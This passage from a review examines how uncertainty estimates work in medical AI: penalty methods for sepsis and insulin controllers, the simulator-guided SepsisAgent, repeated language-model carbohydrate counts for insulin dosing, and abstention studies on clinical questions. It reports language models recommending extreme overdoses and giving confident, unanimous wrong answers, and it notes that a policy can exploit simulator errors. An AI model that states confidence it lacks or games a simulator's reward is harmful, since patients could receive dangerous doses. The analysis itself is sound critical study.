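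Their replacement still simulates patients with several models, but the penalty no longer depends on what the models predict. It depends on N, the number of times the records contain a given treatment in a given state:

penalty = β × √(2 log(1/δ) / N),

where β sets its strength and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. A treatment that appears 100 times has a tenth of the penalty of one that appears once. This penalty is certain to shrink as records accumulate, which is what Osband found missing in dropout at a fixed rate. Nie and colleagues write that the replacement was often the best method in this simulator. But in one of their comparisons its best settings scored 2.8, against 7.9 for a method that simply avoids treatments the doctors were unlikely to choose. Counting also requires a short list of possible states. Training was feasible with 144 states and too slow with 1,440.

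Nie and colleagues mainly found a better way to choose settings such as λ from records alone. The usual method is to train on half of the patients and compare candidate policies on the other half, but the result depends heavily on how the patients are split. Nie and colleagues repeated the random split five times and averaged the estimates. With 1,000 patients, the settings chosen this way led to an average score of 6.75, close to the best candidate's 7.86, while those chosen by ordinary five-part cross-validation led to −1.92. A hospital with few records could therefore easily choose the wrong penalty weight, even if the penalty works.

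### Separating the two uncertainties in sepsis treatment

Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021) used real intensive care records in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*. Every four hours, their program recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses, based on which of 752 states the patient is in. For each combination, it predicts a range of possible returns, described by quantiles (the values below which a tenth, two tenths and so on of the returns fall). Sampling the network's weights several times gives several versions of this range. The epistemic uncertainty is the variance of each quantile between versions, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric uncertainty is the variance between the quantiles after averaging the versions.

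They first tested the two measures on small grids that a program had to cross. When they removed 99% of the training examples for the central square of one grid, epistemic uncertainty was high there. In another grid, a random wind sometimes pushed the program off a cliff, and aleatoric uncertainty was highest where the wind could do the most damage. In the patient data, epistemic uncertainty was mostly low in common states, and high values appeared only in rarer ones.

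Festor and colleagues suggest that clinicians watch the patient closely when aleatoric uncertainty is high, because the outcome depends heavily on chance. When epistemic uncertainty is high, they suggest giving the recommendation little weight. They also suggest that clinicians could concentrate on the most uncertain patients and leave the others largely to the program. That would be safe only if the program's confident recommendations were usually right. Festor and colleagues did not compare the uncertainty with actual errors, and if the sampled models all made the same error about a common patient state, their agreement would look like confidence.

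### An insulin plan that has to suit 100 versions of a patient

A controller can also use the spread without a penalty weight, by requiring a plan to be safe for every sampled model. *Learning Dynamics from Infrequent Output Measurements for Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Control* (Lefringhausen, Springer and Hirche, 2025) applies this to simulated people with type 1 diabetes. Three equations describe the patient's blood glucose, the insulin in the blood and the delayed effect of that insulin. The controller knows the equations but not three of their parameters, which differ between patients. It uses 200 noisy glucose readings from the past 12 hours to plan the insulin for the next six hours.

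To find plausible versions of the patient, the software starts with one guess at the parameters and the patient's initial state. It then proposes a slightly different guess, simulates the 12 hours and compares the result with the readings. In the simplest version, a more plausible guess always replaces the old one, and a guess that is half as plausible replaces it half the time. Over many repetitions, each guess appears in proportion to its plausibility. Lefringhausen and colleagues kept 100 guesses, spaced far enough apart in the sequence to be nearly independent.

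The controller then looks for insulin schedules that each keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL in all 100 versions, and chooses the one with the lowest average penalty. Suppose one schedule leads to lowest glucose values of 95, 80 and 62 in three versions of a patient, and a smaller dose leads to 120, 105 and 85. The first schedule's average is 79, which looks safe, but the controller rejects that schedule because 62 is below the limit of 70.

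Lefringhausen and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated patients. A controller with only one model of the patient broke the glucose limits in 44 runs, and in one of them it drove glucose down to about 60. The controller that planned with several sampled models never broke the limits. Its average penalty, which counts both insulin use and distance from the target glucose level, was about half that of the single-model controller.

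The comparison does not show how much of this improvement came from using many versions, because the controller that used them also had better information about each patient. The single model used typical parameters from the prior distribution, and its controller never fitted them to the patient's readings. A single model with the best-fitting parameters would have been a fairer baseline, much as the constant penalties were in the drone experiments.

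The sampled models also used the same equations as the simulated patients, and the patients' unknown parameters came from the controller's own prior distribution, so the models could not all share an error in their form. Real patients exercise, fall ill and absorb food at varying speeds, so all 100 sampled models could be wrong in the same direction. The simulation also treats meals as known in advance, whereas people with diabetes usually have to estimate the carbohydrate in their food. Even for these simulated patients, zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

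### A language model that consults a patient simulator

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent system, SepsisAgent, which combines a small open language model with a simulator trained on about 14,000 intensive care stays. Every four hours, the language model proposes a few combinations of fluid and vasopressor, the simulator predicts the results, and the language model then prescribes one combination.

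The simulator predicts a mean and a variance for each vital sign and laboratory value. According to Wu and colleagues, it passes only the mean to the language model, and they describe no penalty, abstention or deferral based on the variance. SepsisAgent therefore does not use spread, although the variance could show how much a patient's response varies by chance. Showing where the simulator lacks data would take several simulators instead of one, or a measure of how unfamiliar a case is.

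One of their published examples shows why this matters. A patient with a platelet count of 151 had passed 600 ml of urine in four hours. The language model asked about three amounts of fluid, without a vasopressor:

| Fluid | Predicted lactate | Predicted platelets | Predicted urine over four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.3 | 59 | 56 ml |
| Medium | 2.8 | 220 | 1,719 ml |
| Very high | 1.3 | 181 | 679 ml |

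More fluid should not make platelets drop by more than half and then rise, so much of the difference between the rows probably has nothing to do with the dose. The numbers look more like separate random draws than means, and one of the paper's formulas describes the predicted response as a random draw. The language model chose the very high dose largely because predicted lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, fell to 1.3. If the numbers are draws, predicting the response to each dose ten times would have shown whether that fall was larger than the normal variation between draws.

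Access to the simulator alone did not reliably improve treatment. When Wu and colleagues gave it to three general language models from 2025, all three more often recommended extreme overdoses (a high vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already high). For GPT-4.1-mini, these overdoses rose from 2.18% to 2.87% of decisions. The main problem was that the models chose treatments based on predicted short-term improvements, such as a quick rise in blood pressure, and neglected the later harm from too much fluid or vasopressor.

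Training SepsisAgent inside the simulator reduced extreme overdoses to 0.14% of decisions, slightly below the recorded clinicians' 0.19%. This caution came from the training reward rather than from any measure of uncertainty. The reward included a fixed penalty for breaking treatment guidelines, and large rewards and penalties for simulated survival and death. Fixed rules like these can prevent known mistakes, but the policy can still exploit errors in the simulator while following the guidelines. A spread penalty addresses that problem.

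### What the records leave out

Wu and colleagues could not try SepsisAgent on patients, so they estimated its results from records. One common method gives more weight to patients whose doctors made the same decisions as the new policy. For each decision, it divides the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded dose by the doctors' probability, then multiplies the ratios.

Suppose doctors give dose B 10% of the time, independently at each decision, and the new policy always gives it. After five decisions, a patient who received B every time gets a weight of 100,000, and any other patient gets a weight of zero. Only one patient in 100,000 would have received B all five times, so the full set of 20,092 stays, including those kept for testing, would probably contain no such patient. The real stays in those records average about 12 decisions. Nie and colleagues point out that if the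 data contain only one patient, the usual form of this estimate equals that patient's outcome, whichever policy it is supposed to evaluate.

Other methods fill the gaps with a model's predictions, which reintroduces the model's errors. The methods can also contradict each other. When Wu and colleagues gave the simulator to Gemini 3 Flash, one estimate of its treatment value fell from 8.17 to 4.05 while another rose from 9.09 to 10.01. A developer who chooses λ by such estimates could get a different λ from each method. Low spread between sampled models does not solve this, because none of the models has data on what the untaken dose would have done.

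A spread penalty also favours common practice, even where that practice is poor. Suppose individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, and 2,500 patients received the usual dose, with an average benefit of 5. Another dose has an average benefit of 7, but only 25 patients received it. The standard deviations of the two averages are 10 / √2500 = 0.2 and 10 / √25 = 2. At λ = 2, the usual dose scores 4.6 and the better dose scores only 3. The better dose would need records from 70 patients to score higher than the usual one.

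The program cannot collect those records itself, because it keeps recommending the usual dose. Deferring to a doctor doesn't help much, since the doctor will probably give the usual dose too. Someone has to test the other dose deliberately, for instance in a clinical trial, and the program's high spread could help identify doses worth testing. The bias towards common practice is reasonable where that practice is good and a rare dose could kill. It is harder to defend for sepsis, because the best treatment policy is unclear, as Festor and colleagues note.

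### Deciding when a clinician should take over

Festor and colleagues advise giving uncertain recommendations little weight, but this treats each decision separately. In a long treatment, one dose affects which decisions come later, so the sampled models' predictions can agree about the next four hours while the program is leading the patient into a state for which it has little data. Suppose all the models predict that more fluid will raise a patient's blood pressure, but few recorded patients had already received so much. A threshold on the current spread would let the program give the fluid and call a clinician only afterwards, when the predictions begin to disagree.

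Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021) studied how a program can learn when to defer to a clinician in sequential medical decisions. Their method uses a model of how the patient will develop to compare handing over now with waiting one more step, accounting for the option to defer later. Suppose the estimated chance of survival is 80% if the clinician takes over now and 74% if the program gives one more dose first. The program should hand over immediately, even if its prediction for that dose is very certain. If waiting four hours for a test result would raise the chance to 82%, it should wait, provided the estimates are reliable enough to support such a small difference.

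MOPO's soft penalty has a related effect inside the simulation, because it adds up the uncertainty a policy will encounter over many steps. Yu and colleagues contrast it with MOReL, a method from the same year that ends a simulated treatment once the uncertainty passes a threshold. A soft penalty allows a few uncertain steps if the policy then returns to familiar states. This suits a robot that can regain its balance, but an overdose may cause harm before the patient returns to a familiar state.

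Hospital records show how patients fared when clinicians made the decisions, so they can be used to estimate the outcome of deferring to a clinician more reliably than the outcome of an untried dose. But clinicians had treated those patients from the start. If a program gives unusual doses for two days before it defers, the clinician takes over a patient unlike those in the records, and the estimated benefit of deferring becomes uncertain too.

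## Carbohydrate estimates for insulin doses, asked for hundreds of times

About 2.1 million Americans have type 1 diabetes (AJMC, 2026). Some people with the condition now estimate the carbohydrate in a meal by photographing the plate and asking a language model. To measure how much the answers vary, Tim Street, who writes the blog Diabettech, submitted meal photographs about 500 times each. He published the results as a preprint in April 2026 and summarised them on Diabettech in *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*.

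The insulin dose for a meal depends on how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers. Street assumed 10 grams, so a 60-gram meal needs 6 units, and overestimating the meal by 20 grams adds 2 extra units. For a person whose units each cover 20 grams, the same mistake adds only one unit, but the danger is similar because each unit covers twice as much carbohydrate. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose. Street treats an error of more than 2 units as clinically significant, and one of more than 5 units as a risk of hypoglycaemia severe enough to require another person's help.

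He photographed 13 meals with a phone and sent the photos to four then-current models. The prompt was adapted from iAPS, an open-source automated insulin delivery system that can now use such models to analyze food. Each model received each photo between 495 and 561 times, for 26,904 queries in total, according to the preprint's methods as quoted in a forum post by YeGoblynQueenne. The sampling temperature was 0.01, which should make the answers almost identical, although commercial models still vary at that setting.

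| Model | Median coefficient of variation | Median range (insulin units) | Largest range (insulin units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 2.3 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 2.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 4.7 | 42.9 |

The range is the gap between a model's highest and lowest answers for one photograph, and it grows with the number of answers. If the answers follow a normal distribution, 500 of them span about 6.1 standard deviations on average, and five span only 2.3. So a person who asks a few times will usually see much less disagreement than the table shows. Diabettech's *Almost AGI?*, a follow-up to the study, reports that the latest models still haven't been shown to count carbohydrates better than humans.

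### A scattered paella and a steady sandwich

The largest range came from a photograph of a restaurant paella. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ran from 55 to 484 grams, a difference of 429 grams or 42.9 units of insulin. Street had no reference value for the paella, but at least one of the two extreme estimates must be wrong by 214.5 grams or more, enough to put the dose off by more than 21 units.

The cheese sandwich looked much easier. Its two slices of bread had 20 grams of carbohydrate each, according to the packet, and the cheese had a negligible amount. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 28 grams in all 510 queries, with a coefficient of variation of 0.3%. Every answer was about 12 grams too low, so a person relying on it would inject 1.2 units too little insulin each time.

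Suppose an app declines to answer when its estimates for one photograph differ by more than 20 grams. With all the answers available, it would decline to answer for the paella but give an estimate for the sandwich. Lowering the limit would not fix this in practice, because the sandwich estimates had a standard deviation of only about 0.08 grams, and a limit strict enough to reject them would reject almost every other meal too.

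As with dropout masks, the average squared error is the squared error of the average estimate plus the variance of the estimates. For the sandwich this is (28 − 40)² + 0.08², or 144 + 0.006. Repeated queries reveal only the second term. A large variance guarantees large errors, because the root of the average squared error is never smaller than the standard deviation, but errors can also be large when the variance is small, as they are for the sandwich.

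The penalty rule has the same limitation. If an app estimated 150 grams for a meal with a standard deviation of 60, a penalty weight of 1 would lower the estimate to 90 grams and the dose from 15 units to 9, which would give some protection against an overdose. For the sandwich, the rule would subtract less than a tenth of a gram. That estimate is already too low, so any larger reduction would increase the error.

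Asking different models is more promising, though it can also fail, as the sandwich shows. Both Gemini models agreed with Claude on roughly 28 grams, while GPT-5.4 averaged about 74 grams and varied a lot. The four averages have a standard deviation of about 20 grams, so disagreement between the models would have flagged the sandwich. Without GPT-5.4, the other three would have appeared to confirm one another's underestimates. The mean of all four is 39.5 grams, almost exactly right, but only because GPT-5.4's large overestimate cancelled the other three models' errors.

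Two slices of bread with 14 grams of carbohydrate each would total 28 grams, so the three models may have assumed thinner bread than Street used. If a model relies on a typical value and makes little use of the photograph, its answers will be consistent for reasons unrelated to the meal. Something similar may have happened in another of Street's tests that month, listed by Diabettech (2026). He gave five language models diabetes data from three people and found that the settings they suggested came from the textbook rather than the data.

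The models could also misidentify foods consistently. Claude identified a Bakewell tart as a Linzer torte in all 510 queries. Because those answers share one meaning, their semantic entropy would be zero. The models misidentified food in 8 of the 13 photographs, although some of these mistakes, such as calling a crema catalana a crème brûlée, probably change the carbohydrate estimate very little.

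### Stated confidence compared with spread

Street's prompt also asked each model for a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every food it identified. An app could use such a score to withhold doubtful estimates after a single query, which would be much cheaper than asking repeatedly. But the scores were almost useless for this purpose:

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Correlation with accuracy |
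|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.91 | −0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | −0.14 |

Even the strongest of these correlations would account for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Claude stated a confidence of about 0.80 for both a bakery cookie and the sandwich, but its average error was 1.9 grams for the cookie and 12 grams for the sandwich. Its average error was 17.3 grams when its confidence was above 0.85 and 9.1 grams when its confidence was lower, so an app that showed only its most confident estimates would have kept the ones that were less accurate on average.

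The prompt may be part of the problem. In a forum discussion started by p-e-w, one commenter pointed out that the required format put the confidence score before the carbohydrate estimate and the notes, so the model had to score an estimate it had not yet produced. The format also gave the model no way to decline. Several people in the discussion said that in ordinary conversation, models usually warn that they cannot tell for certain. A different format might have produced more informative scores, so Street's figures for this prompt and these models may not apply to stated confidence in general.

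Street concludes that the only reliable sign of uncertainty is the spread of repeated answers to the same question. His results justify distrusting the confidence scores, but they don't show that spread is more reliable. Showing that would require comparing spread with error across the 52 combinations of model and photograph. Diabettech reports no such comparison, and the preprint's abstract doesn't list one among its outcomes.

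The data would allow only a limited test of whether high spread goes with large errors. Street had reference values for nine of the 13 photographs, which leaves 36 combinations. For three of the nine, he estimated the portions and looked up the composition, and for the churros he estimated both by eye. Only the other five had a packet label or a weighed portion, and limiting the test to those leaves 20 combinations. The four restaurant dishes had no reference value, so the paella, the most striking example of high spread, could not be included.

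In the published results, Claude had the lowest spread overall, and none of its answers for the five best-measured meals would have caused an insulin error above 2 units. GPT-5.4 had a lower median coefficient of variation than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 37% of its answers for those meals were more than 2 units off, compared with 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison is rough because the coefficients cover all 13 photographs and the errors cover only five. But it suggests that a designer choosing between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by consistency alone would have picked the less accurate model.

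Claude's good result also excludes the photograph on which its answers varied most. If none of its answers for the five meals was wrong by more than 20 grams, its answers for any one meal could differ by at most 40 grams. Its largest range was 136 grams, so that must have come from one of the other eight photographs. Street calls Claude the safest of the four for a single query, but warns that none of them is safe for unsupervised insulin dosing.

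One reader objected that the study had no human estimates for comparison. Street replied that researchers have often measured how inaccurate people are, and that the particular danger of these models is that the same model's answers vary so widely. For a single dose, however, the total error matters, whatever its source. A person who always estimates 30 grams too high is in more danger than one whose estimates vary by 10 grams around the right value.

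### How many times to ask

Street advises people to ask three to five times and treat widely differing answers as a sign of uncertainty. How well this works depends on how common the bad answers are. Suppose 5% of a model's answers for a photograph are dangerously high and the rest are about right. If the answers are independent, the chance that n of them include at least one outlier is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The table also gives the chance that the median, the middle answer when they are put in order, is itself an outlier:

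| Times asked | At least one outlier appears | The median is an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 54% | under 0.001% |
| 59 | 95% | under 0.001% |

If one answer in twenty is dangerous, five queries reveal the problem only 23% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it takes 59 queries, or 177 a day for someone who eats three meals. Street's advice is therefore a weak way to find out whether a model is unreliable on a given photograph, and an app that abstains when five answers disagree would usually fail to detect the problem.

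But an outlier does harm only if somebody doses from it. If the first answer is an outlier, the chance that the next four are too is about six in a million, so comparing the five will almost always expose it. If none of the five is an outlier, the person can use any of them without harm. Using the median of five lowers the risk of dosing from an outlier from one in 20 to about one in 860. The average gives less protection. For answers of 58, 60, 60, 62 and 300 grams, the median is 60 and the average is 108, a difference of almost 5 units of insulin.

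This protection disappears when bad answers are common. On the five best-measured meals, 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers would have caused a dosing error above 5 units. If every photograph had that same share of bad answers, all wrong in the same direction, the median of five answers would be off by more than 5 units 1.4% of the time. If all the bad answers came from a single photograph, they would make up about 60% of its answers, and the median for that photograph would be bad 68% of the time. The five answers would usually disagree enough to warn the user, but a person who took the median anyway would often inject a dangerous dose.

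The spread is also hard to judge from so few answers. If the true standard deviation is 10 grams and the answers are normally distributed, the standard deviation of five answers will fall between about 3.5 and 17 grams in 95% of cases. With three answers, the interval is roughly 1.6 to 19 grams. A limit of 8 grams would therefore block the same photograph on some attempts and allow it on others by chance. Asking more times makes the measurement steadier, but it costs more and makes the person wait longer to eat.

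Street found similar variation in an app that uses a person's diabetes data to advise on insulin system settings. According to Diabettech's summary of the test, fifty requests produced 18 different pairs of safety limits, and the headline advice flipped one time in five. At that rate, five requests would all give the same headline advice about a third of the time.

Users can sometimes learn more by reading an answer than by repeating the query. Gemini 3.1 Pro added deli meat to the cheese sandwich in 17.4% of its answers. Five queries would produce this error at least once about 62% of the time, but the person who made the sandwich can spot it whenever it appears. Street therefore advises people to check which foods the model has identified before they use its estimate. This check works only if the app displays the list, and it would not have caught Claude's error, which seems to concern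 the size of the bread.

### Two photographs of the same meal

Street submitted the same photograph each time, whereas a real user might hold the phone at a different angle or move a bowl. In *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, Wang, Lane and Waki (2026) measured the effect of such changes. They collected 20 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same meal. The camera angle differed in ten pairs, and the arrangement of the dishes in the other ten. They sent every photograph 60 times to each of two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and asked for the energy, carbohydrate, protein, fat, fibre and salt in the meal. They used settings that were supposed to make the answers deterministic.

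Their method splits the disagreement within a pair into two parts. Each answer is the model's average for that photograph plus random noise. If one answer is drawn for photograph A and one for photograph B, then

average (answer A − answer B)² = (mean A − mean B)² + variance A + variance B.

The equation has no other terms because the noise in separate requests is independent and averages zero. The first term on the right is the between-photo part, which comes from the change of angle or arrangement. The two variances make up the within-photo part, which is the only part that repeated queries on a single photograph can measure.

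Suppose a model's estimates average 60 grams for one photograph of a meal and 48 grams for the other, with a standard deviation of 5 grams for each:

| Part | Squared difference | Square root, in grams | Root as a share of the 54-gram mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between photographs | 144 | 12.0 | 22% |
| Within photographs | 50 | 7.1 | 13% |
| Total | 194 | 13.9 | 26% |

Wang and colleagues report their results in the form of the last column. The squared differences can be added together, but not their square roots. In this example, someone who kept resubmitting one photograph would see only the within-photo part, 50 out of 194. The answers for the first photograph would vary by about 5 grams around 60, and would not show that a photograph from the other side of the table would have given 48.

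Averaging repeated answers doesn't remove the larger, between-photo part either. With n answers per photograph, the squared difference falls to 144 + 50 / n. Five answers lower it from 194 to 154, and the typical difference from 13.9 grams to 12.4. An unlimited number would still leave 12 grams, or 1.2 units at Street's ratio. The person has to take more photographs to reduce the between-photo part. The ORACLE drone planner varies its velocity estimate for a similar reason.

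GPT-4o's and GPT-5.1's answers varied by similar amounts across repeated queries on the same photograph, but GPT-5.1's varied more overall, mainly because they changed more from one photograph to the other. Testing on single photographs would have missed the newer model's greater sensitivity to how the picture was taken. GPT-4o's answers changed more when dishes were rearranged than when the camera angle changed, while GPT-5.1's changed about equally in both cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that the newer model picks up finer visual details, which helps it recognise food but also makes its answers shift with changes that don't matter.

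They also found that relative variability was lowest for energy, fairly low for carbohydrate and protein, and higher for nutrients such as salt and fibre. They attribute this to how much a camera can record. Salt, for example, is mostly invisible, so the model's estimate depends on what it learned from similar dishes, and many values are plausible. If they are right, answers vary more for nutrients about which a photograph gives less information. But the study had no true values for any of the meals, so it cannot show whether the photographs or nutrients with more varied answers also had larger errors. Lane and Waki hold shares in a start-up that wants to sell this kind of technology, though their results do little to promote it.

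They advise combining several photographs of a meal, and several answers for each photograph, if the user will accept the delay and cost. In Diabettech's *Why is the cheese sandwich the downfall of AI carb counting*, Street tried an app that already takes three photographs from different angles. The app underestimated carbohydrate by 38.5% on average over a small set of foods. Its five estimates for a cheese sandwich ranged from about 16 to 22 grams, all well below his own figure. Using more angles can average out errors that vary with the angle, but not an error that is the same in every photograph.

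Correcting that kind of error takes information that the photographs don't contain. One of Street's readers always uses a plate of known diameter and depth and includes the measurements in the prompt, which he says makes the portion estimates more reliable. Street's *DTN-UK statement on Large Language Models*, written for a British diabetes technology network in January 2026, says that details such as the weight of the food make the estimates significantly more accurate. It accepts language models for a first estimate of carbohydrate but says they cannot safely recommend insulin doses. An app that declines to answer could therefore ask for a weight or a packet label instead of another photograph. Weighing food at home takes a minute with a kitchen scale, but diners in a restaurant, where Street photographed the paella, usually have neither a scale nor a label.

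## Language models that may decline clinical questions

Many clinical questions have a fixed list of possible answers, such as a set of diagnoses, whereas a carbohydrate estimate can be wrong by any number of grams. A program that picks from a list can abstain when its repeated answers disagree. It can compare those answers directly, whereas semantic entropy first groups free-text answers by meaning. Researchers can also count the errors that remain among the cases it answers.

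### Diagnoses from doctors' notes

In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025), Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues tested language models that read a medical text and give a probability to every label on a list. Unlike chatbots, these models cannot write an answer. In the three largest tasks, they used 260,195 hospital records to predict death, chose one of 363 diagnoses for each of 9 million outpatient records, and assigned each of 115,250 hospital records about five diagnosis codes from a list of 50.

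The simplest measure of uncertainty was the model's highest probability in a single pass, with a lower value indicating more uncertainty. For Monte Carlo dropout, Vazhentsev and colleagues ran each text through the model 20 times and calculated either the variance of the probabilities or the highest average probability. Other methods measured how far the model's internal representation of a text lay from those of its training texts. Hybrid methods combined this distance with the single-pass probability.

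To compare the methods, they removed the most uncertain cases step by step, up to half of the total, and measured performance on the rest. A score of 0 is no better than removing cases at random, and 1 is the best possible:

| Uncertainty measure | Death | Outpatient diagnosis | Diagnosis codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, single pass | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Variance over 20 dropout passes | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
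| Highest probability after averaging 20 passes | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.23 |
| Distance from training texts | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Best hybrid | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Dropout variance was among the best measures when the task was predicting death, but it did worse than a single pass for outpatient diagnosis and slightly worse than chance for diagnosis codes. Averaging the passes, which does not measure their disagreement, helped with outpatient diagnosis.

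The failure on diagnosis codes may come from records with many plausible codes. The probabilities of these codes vary a lot between passes, but the model may still get most of them right, so removing these records would lower the score.

Vazhentsev and colleagues' figures for predicting death are also inconsistent. With only two outcomes, the highest probability and the entropy must rank cases identically, yet the paper reports 0.38 for one and −0.27 for the other. At least one figure is probably wrong, which makes the advantage of dropout over a single pass less certain. The paper also tested the methods on five depression and anxiety datasets of 190 to 557 people each, but those results were too noisy to rank them.

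Without abstention, the model diagnosed 72% of outpatient cases correctly. Deferring the 40% of cases that the best hybrid rated most uncertain raised accuracy by 15%. The error rate among answered cases therefore fell from about 28% to about 13% if the increase is in percentage points, or to about 17% if it is relative.

### An explicit option to abstain

A language model that answers multiple-choice questions can abstain more directly if one of the options is to abstain. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called MedAbstain. It uses 1,007 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private set. Each question has four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with a key fact removed, and one with both changes. The paper tests open models with up to 32 billion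 parameters and four GPT models from 2024 and 2025.

Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which builds a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%. Suppose a developer has 19 past questions with known answers. Each question's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, so a high score means the model did badly. If a new question resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores. It therefore has an 18 in 20 (90%) chance of being no higher than the 18th-lowest past score.

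If that past score is 0.85, the set for a new question includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. Suppose the model gives pneumonia 0.70, pulmonary embolism 0.20, heart failure 0.07 and asthma 0.03. The set would contain pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, so a clinician would have to decide between them. If the model gave pneumonia 0.96 instead, the set would contain only pneumonia. A system could abstain whenever the set has more than one answer.

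The 90% is an average over all questions, so sets with one answer can be wrong more than 10% of the time if larger sets are wrong less often. The method doesn't need repeated sampling, because it uses the probabilities behind a single answer.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering the option to abstain increased uncertainty and abstention far more than removing a key fact did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped little. Among the Qwen2.5 models on MedQA, for instance, abstention rose from 9% at 0.5 billion parameters to 38% at 7 billion, then fell to 13% at 14 billion. Turning on the Qwen models' reasoning mode made them slightly less likely to abstain.

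Part of the increase in uncertainty is an artefact of the extra option, which allows larger sets. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o mini's sets on MedQA contained all five answers for every question, and all six once the option to abstain was added. Such sets always include the correct answer but are useless to a clinician. For Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, with direct answers and no examples, removing a key fact enlarged the sets slightly more than adding the option did. A safe system should become more uncertain when facts are missing than when an option is added, since an extra option doesn't make a question harder.

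More abstention is useful only if it reduces errors among the questions answered. That error rate can be calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates, here for MedQA with direct answers and no examples:

| Model | Errors without the option | Abstained | Errors among answered questions | Abstained with a key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.7% | 38.2% | 38.4% | 48.9% |
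| Qwen2.5 14B | 38.9% | 13.1% | 37.0% | 21.4% |
| Phi-4 | 30.9% | 1.3% | 32.2% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 2.7% | 29.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.9% | 0% | 20.0% | 0% |

Only the two Qwen models made fewer errors on the questions they answered, and Qwen2.5 7B had to abstain on more than a third of the questions to do so. The other three made slightly more. The option to abstain therefore led some models to abstain more often, but mostly not on the questions they would have got wrong. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the models that one answer was correct and asked them to do their best to select it.

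The zeros for GPT-4.1 may not be real measurements. The published tables list zero for all four GPT models in every version, even the versions without an option to abstain, for which the open models' entries are blank.

Human annotators checked 49 questions that had been put to Qwen models with a key fact removed. They judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of them. The models abstained on seven questions, including five of those 38, and answered the other 33.

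### Unanimous votes for dangerous answers

Repeated sampling might detect uncertainty that a model does not express by choosing to abstain. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, put 200 written radiology questions to 34 open models, with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. They sampled 20 answers per question at a temperature of 0.7, or three to five for the three models that were most expensive to run. The answer with the most votes won, and its confidence was

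confidence = 1 − entropy of the votes / log(number of options + 1),

where the added 1 stands for invalid replies. Confidence is 1 when all the votes agree. With four options, a split of 19 to 1 gives 0.88 and a split of 18 to 2 gives just under 0.80.

A radiologist marked every option that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if someone acted on it. Wind and colleagues counted an answer as dangerously overconfident if it was wrong, marked as risky and had a confidence of at least 0.80. With four options and 20 votes, reaching that confidence takes at least 19 votes for the same answer. They did not let the models abstain, but the count shows how many dangerous answers would pass a rule that abstains below 0.80.

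They repeated the test with different information added to the question. The percentages are shares of all questions, averaged over the models:

| Information supplied | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident | Of these, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Short explanation by a radiologist | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| The same, plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
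| Retrieved reference text | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 5.7% |

The last column uses a stricter limit of 0.90, which only a unanimous vote can reach with 20 samples or fewer. Raising the limit from 0.80 to 0.90 therefore removes very few of the dangerous answers. The bottom figure in this column covers 32 of the models.

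When the prompt contained only the question, about two-thirds of the high-risk errors had near-unanimous votes, so abstaining when the votes were more divided would have prevented only about a third of these errors. These fractions are approximate because Wind and colleagues counted high-risk errors from a single answer at temperature 0 but measured overconfidence from the votes.

If a model gives dangerous answers by near-unanimous vote on 8% of all questions, at least 8% of its near-unanimous answers are dangerous, and harmless errors would add to the share that are wrong. The table does not give that share directly, because its percentages also include questions with split votes. Where a harmful action is 100 times as bad as abstaining, the risk of harm must be below 1%. Even a unanimous vote, the most agreement 20 votes can show, is therefore not enough to justify acting.

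The radiologist's explanation greatly reduced dangerous answers, but its author knew the correct answer, so this result shows the best possible case. The multi-step search, which is more realistic, improved accuracy over simple retrieval but raised dangerous overconfidence from 5.7% to 8.0%. Every model received the same report for a given question, so a misleading report could lead them all to the same error. On one chest question, six of the 34 models chose a high-risk answer after simple retrieval, and all 34 did so after the multi-step search.

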